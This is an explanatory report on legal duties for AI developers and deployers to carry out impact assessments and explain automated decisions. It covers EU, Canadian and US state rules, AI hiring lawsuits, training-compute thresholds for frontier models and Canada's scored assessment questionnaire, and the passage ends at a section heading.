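# Mandatory impact assessments and transparency in decision-making for AI developers: what they require and how they are enforced

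## What these duties are and where they came from

Several governments now require organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess and reduce the harm their systems could do, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let others check this work. The central document is the impact assessment, which is usually written before a system is used and describes whom it could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The European Union, Canada, several US states and New York City have adopted such rules since 2018. Most of these rules cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Newer ones cover the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

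Hiring shows how the duties fit together. In December 2025 Erin Kistler, a product manager with a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience, applied for two senior product jobs on PayPal's website. The application links led to a web address belonging to Eightfold AI, a California company whose software rates candidates for employers. Kistler didn't get an interview, and the next month she and another applicant sued Eightfold. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), gives an unusually detailed account of how the software produces its ratings, much of it taken from Eightfold's engineering blog.

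The software first compares the text of the job description and the candidate's profile. It then assesses how many of the required skills the candidate has, whether her past job titles lead up to the one on offer, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and the people who have done the job well. A model fitted to tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks the applicants. Kistler alleges that Eightfold also gathers social media profiles, location data and internet activity records, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold denies the claims. Kistler does not know her score, and her lawyers could plead only "upon information and belief" that the software scored her at all.

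Before PayPal switched the tool on, an impact assessment would have examined what could go wrong. For example, the model could repeat past recruiters' preferences because it was fitted to past hiring, and one of its features may favour applicants who resemble the hiring manager. Risk management means reducing such risks, for instance by dropping the feature or having a recruiter read a sample of the low-scoring applications. An explanation of her result would tell Kistler that software had rated her and which facts counted against her, so that she could point out any that were wrong. In an audit, someone independent of both companies would test the tool, perhaps by comparing the shares of men and women who score above the cut-off.

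Kistler, a class action against an AI hiring platform, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that Congress wrote in 1970 for credit bureaus and background checkers. The act entitles job applicants to notice that an employer will obtain a report on them, a copy before the employer rejects them because of it, and a chance to dispute errors. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case as pending in federal court. The outcome depends largely on whether a company that scores applicants is a "consumer reporting agency" under the act. If so, applicants have had many of these rights for half a century; otherwise, they would have to get them from the newer AI laws.

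### Developers and deployers

Eightfold is the developer here (the EU term is "provider"), the company that builds the system and puts it on the market. PayPal is the deployer, the company that uses the system in its own work. Nearly every law in this field divides its duties between the two because the developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, while the deployer knows who applied, where it set the cut-off, and whom it hired.

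Colorado's 2026 statute divides duties between developers and deployers in the usual way. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give their customers documentation of a tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell the person affected that the tool is in use and, after an unfavourable decision, give them a plain description of the part it played. The act covers tools that materially influence a "consequential decision", meaning one about matters such as work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits.

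Where no AI statute applies, courts have to decide how far a developer's liability extends. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. The federal court in San Francisco refused to treat Workday as an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026) reports that the agency theory was later limited to what Workday's own AI does, which excludes screening on criteria an employer chose. It also reports that the court later declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant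 data because the data belong to the employers. As a result, the company best placed to change a model may not have the records that would show whether the model discriminates.

### Following a process and reaching a result

The two lawsuits also rest on different kinds of duty. Kistler claims that Eightfold skipped required steps, namely disclosure, consent and a way to correct mistakes. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) stresses that she does not claim Eightfold's scores were biased. A company can breach a process duty like this even if its tool is fair. Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs rely on discrimination law, which is about results. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge let them pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such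 as gaps in their employment history. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools look only at qualifications. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate, and on 9 March 2027 it will hear the request to run the case as a full class action.

Impact assessments are process duties, and so are most of the disclosure rules in this field. Their advantage is that a regulator can check compliance, such as whether a company made the assessment, without first deciding what a fair score would be. But a company can file a thorough assessment of a bad system and go on using it, unless some other rule forbids the result.

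Result duties address the harm itself, but someone has to notice and prove it. Numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet Claims Journal describes little litigation over them so far. Experts told the publication that this is because such suits are complex and many applicants never learn that software assessed them. Process duties can therefore matter even to someone who cares only about results, because a discrimination claim needs notices and records to get started.

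### Decisions about individuals and general-purpose models

A hiring score serves one purpose, so a law can require its users to identify in advance whom it affects, count who passes, and give each rejected person a reason. These requirements don't work well for a general-purpose model, which may draft contracts and debug software for customers its developer has never met. Lawmakers have therefore asked the developers of the largest models about capabilities and accidents instead, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. California and New York apply these duties to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers disclose information to the public or to a government office because there is no rejected applicant to notify.

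The categories overlap when a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model. Each company is then responsible for its own part, the model or the tool.

### From environmental statements to AI

The impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as highways, before committing to them, and to publish the findings in an environmental impact statement. The act prohibits uninformed decisions but does not require agencies to choose the least harmful option. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency that has properly studied the damage may still go ahead. The idea is that officials who must describe the harm in public will often decide differently.

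Privacy law adopted the impact assessment from environmental law. Since 2002, US federal agencies have had to make privacy impact assessments for many of their computer systems, and in May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended the idea to private companies. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Such uses include systematic automated evaluation of individuals as a basis for decisions with legal effects. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), a comparison by the US privacy group EPIC, finds no duty in the GDPR to test for bias or to publish the assessment. The lack of a duty to publish is a large departure from the environmental model, which relied on readers outside the agency.

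Researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York wanted to bring those readers back. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) put the idea to a task force that New York City was about to appoint, and Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) worked it out that April in a longer report with the same main title. Their proposal was for public agencies only. Before acquiring an automated decision system, an agency would

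- publish its definition of such systems, and the purpose, reach and timetable of each one it has or plans;
- assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and work out how to address them;
- plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running;
- take comments from the public.

People could then challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct, and the agency would renew the assessment over time. The assessment was meant to come before the agency signed a contract, while the public and elected officials could still push back. The duty was also meant to apply however an agency acquired a system, because agencies don't buy every system they use. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

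Reisman and colleagues wrote that environmental impact statements have "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but have made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and kept the public informed. They expected similar results from algorithmic assessments, which they warned would not be a panacea.

Canada was early to make algorithmic assessments compulsory. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019 and binds federal agencies that use software to make or help make administrative decisions. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian version as a checklist. The agency's answers place the system on a scale of impact levels. Effects at level III are often ongoing and hard to reverse, and those at level IV are irreversible. According to EPIC, the directive requires both bias testing and publication, unlike the GDPR.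 It does not include third-party testing, so it omits the role that AI Now proposed for outside researchers.

Private companies were harder to regulate. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argued that legislators were too reluctant to act and that companies should voluntarily adopt impact statements, codes of conduct and whistleblower protections. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the same year, would have required companies with large user bases to conduct assessments, but Congress did not pass it.

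The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, took most of its mechanisms from product safety law. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and its developer must show that it does in a conformity assessment before sale. This is closer to a duty of result than anything in environmental impact assessment law, because studying the system is not enough. Article 27 keeps the older approach by requiring certain deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system.

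### The main laws in December 2026

Many of these duties are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the EU did not change the timetable for the bans on certain practices, the duties for general-purpose models or, with one limited exception, the transparency duties. Colorado's new act replaced a 2024 law whose impact assessment requirements never took effect.

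| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Public and private organisations that control the use of personal data | DPIA before high-risk uses | May 2018 |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Federal agencies | Published algorithmic impact assessment | 1 April 2019 |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Yearly independent bias audit, with a published summary; notice to candidates | 5 July 2023 (start of enforcement) |
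| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Developers of these models | Technical documentation; risk assessment for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency (EU) | Developers and deployers of systems such as chatbots and image generators | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
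| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit (EU) | Developers and deployers | Risk management, documentation and conformity assessment; FRIA for certain deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices (EU) | Developers and deployers | Risk management, documentation and conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
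| Privacy regulations on risk assessments and automated decision-making technology (California) | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Risk assessment; notice, opt-out and access for consumers | 1 January 2026 for new risky uses of data; 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Frontier developers, chiefly the largest | Publishing and following a framework for catastrophic risk; reporting safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
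| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Publishing and following a framework for catastrophic risk; reporting safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Automated Decision-Making Technology act (Colorado) | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence consequential decisions | Documentation for deployers; notice, explanation, correction and human review for consumers | 1 January 2027 |

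A system already on the EU market when its high-risk date arrives comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years outside those rules, provided the developer didn't significantly change its design. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

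## Which developers and systems are covered

Laws on automated decisions cover systems used for certain purposes, such as hiring or lending, and whether the US laws apply also depends on how far the software determines the outcome. Laws on general-purpose models apply based on size, measured by the computation used to train the model and, in the US states, also by the developer's revenue.

### What the system is for

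The EU AI Act lists its high-risk uses in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as public benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The entries are narrower than the headings. The employment entry includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The credit entry excludes fraud detection.

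Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could rank résumés with it. An employer who uses it that way changes its purpose, and Article 25 then makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the chatbot's original provider to give the employer technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave an employer with a provider's duties but without the information needed to fulfil them.

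A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs a third-party check before sale. The amendment narrowed this route by excluding software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a passenger in the doorway is still a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times usually isn't. Nine civil-society groups object in a joint position, *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), that companies could present systems with serious effects on workers as mere optimisation tools.

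The US state lists are shorter than Annex III and cover some different decisions. California's privacy regulations apply to decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado's act adds insurance and essential government services. Annex III covers policing and border control, which neither state's list includes, but it has no general entry for private housing. A landlord's tenant-screening tool can therefore fall outside it unless the tool assesses creditworthiness. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion.

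### How a provider can take a listed system out

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this judgement itself, without prior approval. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, shown here with examples from hiring:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
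- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter the recruiter has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a check on whether one recruiter marks applicants lower than her colleagues do.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the applications.

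Under the AI Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. The four conditions cover minor tasks around a decision, but a profile is already a judgement about the person, and whoever makes the decision starts from it. A tool that predicts how well applicants would do the job clearly profiles them. A filter that checks only whether they hold a driving licence is a harder case, because it's doubtful that looking up one fact counts as evaluating someone.

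A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. As adopted in 2024, the Act required the entry to identify the provider, the system, and the system's purpose and status, and to name the condition the provider was relying on. The entry also had to summarise the grounds for the exemption and list the member states where the system was available. The 2026 amendment removed the requirements for the summary and the list of member states.

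The European Commission had wanted to abolish this registration altogether. It argued that registration costs too much for systems that, by definition, pose no significant risk, and that authorities could still request the provider's written assessment. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but accepted part of the argument. The amendment's recitals call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and describe the shorter entry as more proportionate.

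EDRi and its partners reply that authorities can't request a document from a company they don't know about, which is a strong argument against abolishing the register. Against the shorter entry, they argue that outsiders will find it harder to follow a system across borders or to judge whether its provider classified it correctly. The Commission's argument depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, which the deleted summary would have helped outsiders check. The shorter entry also seems to save providers little, since they have to work out their grounds for the written assessment anyway and presumably know where they sell their products. A researcher can still find a résumé tool whose provider calls it "preparatory", but the entry won't show why, or which country's authority to contact.

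### How much the software has to matter

The US decision laws apply only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and each law sets a different threshold.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so someone who only clicks "approve" does not qualify.

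New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

Colorado's wording is broader. According to the Colorado General Assembly, automated decision-making technology includes software whose rankings or scores "guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The act's duties apply if the tool materially influences a consequential decision. In the ordinary sense of those words, a ranking can materially influence a decision without being the most important factor.

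Suppose 200 people apply for a job. A tool predicts from their résumés how well each would perform and ranks them. A recruiter reads the ranking and chooses eight people to interview. Whether the tool is covered depends partly on what she does between reading the ranking and choosing.

| Law | She reads all 200 résumés and gives the ranking less weight than experience | She opens only the top 20 résumés |
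|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies, because the tool profiles applicants | Applies, for the same reason |
| Colorado | Applies if the ranking materially influenced her choice, which is likely if it changed who got an interview | Applies |
| New York City | Does not apply, because another criterion weighs more | Probably applies, because the ranking alone eliminated 180 people |
| California | Does not apply, if she understands the ranking and is free to depart from it | Probably applies to the 180 people whose résumés nobody read |

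Under the EU's test, the recruiter's conduct is irrelevant, so the developer can work out before the first sale that its product is high-risk. For a new tool, the duties start only in December 2027. Under the American laws, coverage depends on what the employer does with the tool, so the same product can be regulated at one customer and unregulated at another. This is awkward for a Colorado developer, whose duty to supply documentation depends on how its customers use the tool.

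The facts are also hard to establish. New York's test requires an employer to know how much weight a recruiter gave to the ranking, and the recruiter may not know either, because she saw it before she opened any résumés. Employers make the initial judgement, and many have decided that the law doesn't cover them. California's conditions are easier to check because training records and logs of opened files are evidence of what the recruiter knew and read. An employer there can either comply with the rules on automated decisions or stay outside them by paying someone to read the résumés properly. Staying outside the rules this way may be just as good for applicants, provided that person really does read the résumés.

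### Training computation and revenue

Since a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate, lawmakers chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training as the trigger. A common estimate for language models is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a tenth of that. On 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard training hardware of 2023 and 2024, 10^26 operations take roughly three months.

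A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the EU's AI Office can exempt it or bring in a model below the threshold, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The American thresholds don't allow these exceptions. California's definition, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, also counts the computing operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, which is one it intends to train using more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same thresholds, as does an Illinois act that begins to take effect on 1 January 2027.

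Most of the duties in these states apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This exempts small companies from these duties, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and still be subject only to the lighter duties.

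Computation is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins and has to pay for every operation. It also used to track capability well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supported its use because larger training runs had produced more capable models, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm. The paper advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

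Forecasters mostly worried that fixed thresholds would catch too many models as training runs grew. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold.

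### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, in large part because algorithms had improved. This gives regulators the opposite reason to worry. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less", and relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after the first stage. California's legal count also includes that later training.

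This does not exempt Anthropic from the state laws. Kaplan wrote "most", and a commenter on the same LessWrong page guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. A single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million.

However, this does not make the developer's other models frontier models. California requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The framework that large developers must publish also concerns their frontier models. A company could therefore be covered by the act because of one very large model and still release a smaller, equally capable one without the report. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but these laws would not require a competitor in the same position to do so. A developer whose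 models all stay below 10^26 operations is covered by none of the three state laws, however capable its models are.

The EU is less exposed for now, because a model trained with half the computation of the American threshold still uses five times the European one, and the AI Office can add models individually. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than the EU threshold of 10^25 in three.

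Developers often train a small model on text generated by a larger one, and the EU and California may also count the compute for this differently. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate the text in the total. California's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications, so it's unclear whether the larger model's compute counts.

The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Kaplan's article said that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders would have placed some models on the wrong side of the law's threshold. The department stopped taking comments on 1 June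 2026, six months before his disclosure.

One possible substitute is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November as a basis for limits that companies would adopt themselves. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations doesn't. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A legal threshold based on loss alone wouldn't account for any dangerous abilities a model gained in that stage.

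California's government has also proposed rules that would depend less on thresholds. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Such broad standards would cover a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. They would also cover many companies whose models could not cause a catastrophe, so the state would still need some measure of risk to decide how much to require of each company.

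## How an impact assessment is carried out

Most assessment laws set out the same steps. The organisation describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people affected, lists the harms, judges how likely and severe each one is, and chooses measures against them. It then decides whether to go ahead, files the assessment with whoever is entitled to see it, and updates it when something changes. The laws differ in how much they require at each step. Four texts show the range: Article 35 of the GDPR on data protection impact assessments, Article 27 of the AI Act on fundamental rights impact assessments, section 7152 of California's privacy regulations, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The last is still a bill, which its sponsors rewrote in much greater detail in 2022 and reintroduced in 2023 and 2025.

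### Who makes the assessment

In the EU, deployers carry out the FRIA. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer of a system that assesses creditworthiness or prices life or health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that ranks job applicants with new software will therefore need a FRIA once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. A private employer like PayPal will not need one for its hiring, even if it buys the same software, but it will almost certainly need a DPIA, because ranking applicants is a systematic evaluation of the kind covered by Article 35 of the GDPR.

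California requires the business that uses the data to carry out the assessment. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) lists six activities that require one, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information and using automated technology for a significant decision. Another, new in US state privacy law, is training such technology on personal information, which includes retraining and fine-tuning. A developer in California may therefore have to carry out an assessment before it has any customers. The US bill would cover both developers and deployers above certain size thresholds.

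Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a company whose product uses "high-impact" AI need only "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. High-impact AI includes systems used for hiring and loan screening. Companies have a commercial incentive to do the assessment, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The act's other duties for high-impact AI, such as risk management and human oversight, are mandatory.

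A deployer needs the developer's help to assess a model it didn't build. Article 27 requires the deployer to take account of the information the developer supplies under Article 13, mainly in the instructions for use. These give the system's purpose, its measured accuracy, the foreseeable situations in which it could do harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. In similar cases the deployer may also rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the developer has made. This saves work, but the developer's assessment may miss risks particular to one deployer, because a developer with 300 customers is unlikely to know which of them get many applicants with foreign diplomas.

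California's rule on this is broader. A developer that has trained decision technology on personal information and makes it available to another business for significant decisions must give that business all the facts it has that the business needs for its own assessment. Francis and Gluck point out that the regulations don't explain what "available" means. The rule could cover only companies that market their product for such decisions, or it could also cover the maker of a general chatbot whose customer uses it to reject tenants. Either way, the developer has to share only the facts it already has, so if it never tested its tool on applicants over 60, it has no results for that group to share.

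### Describing the system and the people it affects

The stated purpose matters because the assessor judges everything else against it. An employer that writes only "better recruitment" can justify almost any use of data. California rules out generic phrases such as "to improve our services". The business must also record the minimum personal information it needs, where the information comes from and roughly how many people it concerns. For automated decisions, it must also explain the technology's logic, assumptions and limitations, and how the output will lead to a decision. The GDPR's list is shorter but requires the business to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An employer would have to explain, for instance, why it can't choose interviewees without collecting their social media profiles.

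Article 27 focuses on the deployer's own procedure. The council would write down where it uses the ranking in its hiring process, how often it will use the tool and over what period. Of the four texts, only the US bill would also require an evaluation of the process that the software would replace. Without that baseline, readers of the assessment can't tell whether a tool that overlooks some good candidates is still better than tired recruiters skimming 200 résumés.

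The council must then name the categories of people and groups that its use of the tool is likely to affect, such as applicants with disabilities or people who trained abroad. DPIAs usually start from the people whose data the organisation processes. EDRi and its partners argue that this can miss effects on fundamental rights that come from the automation itself, the design of the system or non-personal data. For example, software that uses neighbourhood statistics to decide where to send benefit inspectors affects residents it holds no data about.

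None of the three adopted laws gives affected people a firm right to be heard. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their views "where appropriate". California requires a business to involve employees whose duties include the processing, but lets it choose whether to consult applicants, advocacy groups or outside experts on bias. Article 27 of the EU AI Act has no consultation step. The US bill would require consultation with outside stakeholders as far as possible.

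### Listing and weighing the harms

California gives eight examples of harm: data breaches, discrimination, loss of control over personal information, coercion into sharing it, and economic, physical, reputational and psychological harm. The two EU laws refer to people's rights instead, so the assessor has to work out, for example, what would violate the right to non-discrimination in a particular hiring process.

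The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the GDPR's recitals use the same two measures, but neither law provides a formula. Suppose the council receives 10,000 applications a year, 600 of them from people with a gap in their employment because of illness or caring for relatives. If the tool wrongly puts one in five of these 600 below the cut-off, 120 people a year lose a fair chance at an interview. The severity depends on the person. Someone with other offers loses little, while someone out of work may lose months of income. The council can't undo the harm once it has filled the job.

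The council can count the 600 in its past applications, but the "one in five" has to come from the developer's tests or the council's own trial. The US bill would require such testing, with results broken down by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. EPIC found no duty to test for bias in the GDPR. EU deployers have also had a legal reason to avoid testing for ethnic bias, because it usually requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers use such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias, but does not require them to look for it.

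### Choosing measures and deciding whether to go ahead

In a FRIA, the deployer describes its human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain. The council might name the recruiter who will reread low-ranked applications and the office that handles objections. The developer, who has to manage risks continuously, is largely responsible for preventing the harm. California's regulations list optional safeguards, such as encryption, outside advice and procedures to ensure that the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

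The harm that remains may still seem too large. Drafts of California's regulations would have prohibited processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The agency dropped this ban, according to Goodwin (2025), and the final version describes restricting or prohibiting such processing only as "the goal" of an assessment. A business that finds its tool more harmful than useful therefore has no express duty to abandon it. But it must record whether it will proceed, and someone with the authority to take part in that decision must approve the assessment by name, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know about the harm.

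Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds a high residual risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority can advise changes or forbid the processing. But the organisation itself judges how much risk remains, so it can avoid the consultation by concluding that its measures are good enough. Article 27 requires no such consultation. The US bill would require companies to try to eliminate or reduce serious negative effects, and to justify any that remained by showing a compelling interest they could not satisfy in another way.

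| | DPIA (GDPR) | FRIA (AI Act) | California | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, on request or in a consultation | The market surveillance authority, which gets a completed template | The privacy agency gets yearly figures; the agency or the attorney general can demand the report within 30 days | The Federal Trade Commission gets a yearly summary |
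| When to update | When the risk changes | When any listed element changes or goes out of date | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | Continuously, with yearly reporting |

The yearly reports that California requires from businesses contain almost nothing about the systems they assess. A business reports how many assessments it made, for which kinds of activity and with which categories of data, and an executive attests that the information is true. The first report, covering 2026 and 2027, is due on 1 April 2028. Earlier drafts of the rules would have required businesses to submit a shortened version of each assessment, including why the processing was needed and what protections were in place. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that businesses that already used personal data in risky ways before 2026 have until 31 December 2027 to assess those uses, and must keep every version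 of the assessment for at least five years.

According to Francis and Gluck, a business must identify the benefits and negative impacts of its processing, but doesn't have to include either, even in the full report that regulators can demand. An investigator would read about the safeguards and have to infer the harms from them. That makes it difficult to check whether the business sensibly weighed the benefits against the harms, which is the main purpose of the assessment.

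The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, said that a FRIA "shall complement" an existing DPIA. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. EDRi and its partners accept this where the DPIA covers the same point, but they fear that deployers will claim it covers everything, although most DPIAs in practice concentrate on data security. The AI Office, which must write the FRIA template, could prevent much of this overclaiming by including a separate question for each element of Article 27. A council would then have to point to the page of its DPIA that deals with, for example, complaints. California similarly lets a company reuse an assessment made for another law if it adds whatever is missing.

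### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal agencies assess a system by filling in an online questionnaire, which calculates how strictly the government will treat the system. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, was updated in May 2026 and has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Most of the questions have fixed answers that carry points.

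| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points for the risk answers to get the raw impact score, R.
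2. Add the points for the mitigation answers to get the mitigation score, M.
3. If M is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, multiply R by 0.85. Otherwise leave R as it is. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169 and read off the level: I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75%, and IV above that.

With percentages rounded to the nearest whole number, level I ends at 43 points, level II at 85 and level III at 127. A project with a raw score of 90 and 61 mitigation points is at level III. One more mitigation point reduces its score to 76.5, which is level II. Mitigation does not change the level of most projects, because the deduction lowers the level only if the raw score is between 44 and 50, 86 and 100, or 128 and 150.

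The level determines what the agency has to do. At level I the software may decide without human involvement, and the agency does not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected, though it must publish a general explanation of common results. Level II adds a peer review. At levels III and IV a human has to make the final decision. The original 2019 directive also required the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to approve level IV systems. The agency completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version.

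In the scoring, questions about data can contribute slightly more points than questions about the system's effects on people. An official who doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, since the agency gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. An agency that hasn't found out whether its system creates barriers for disabled people gets the same score as one that has checked and found none.

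### A published case: employment insurance

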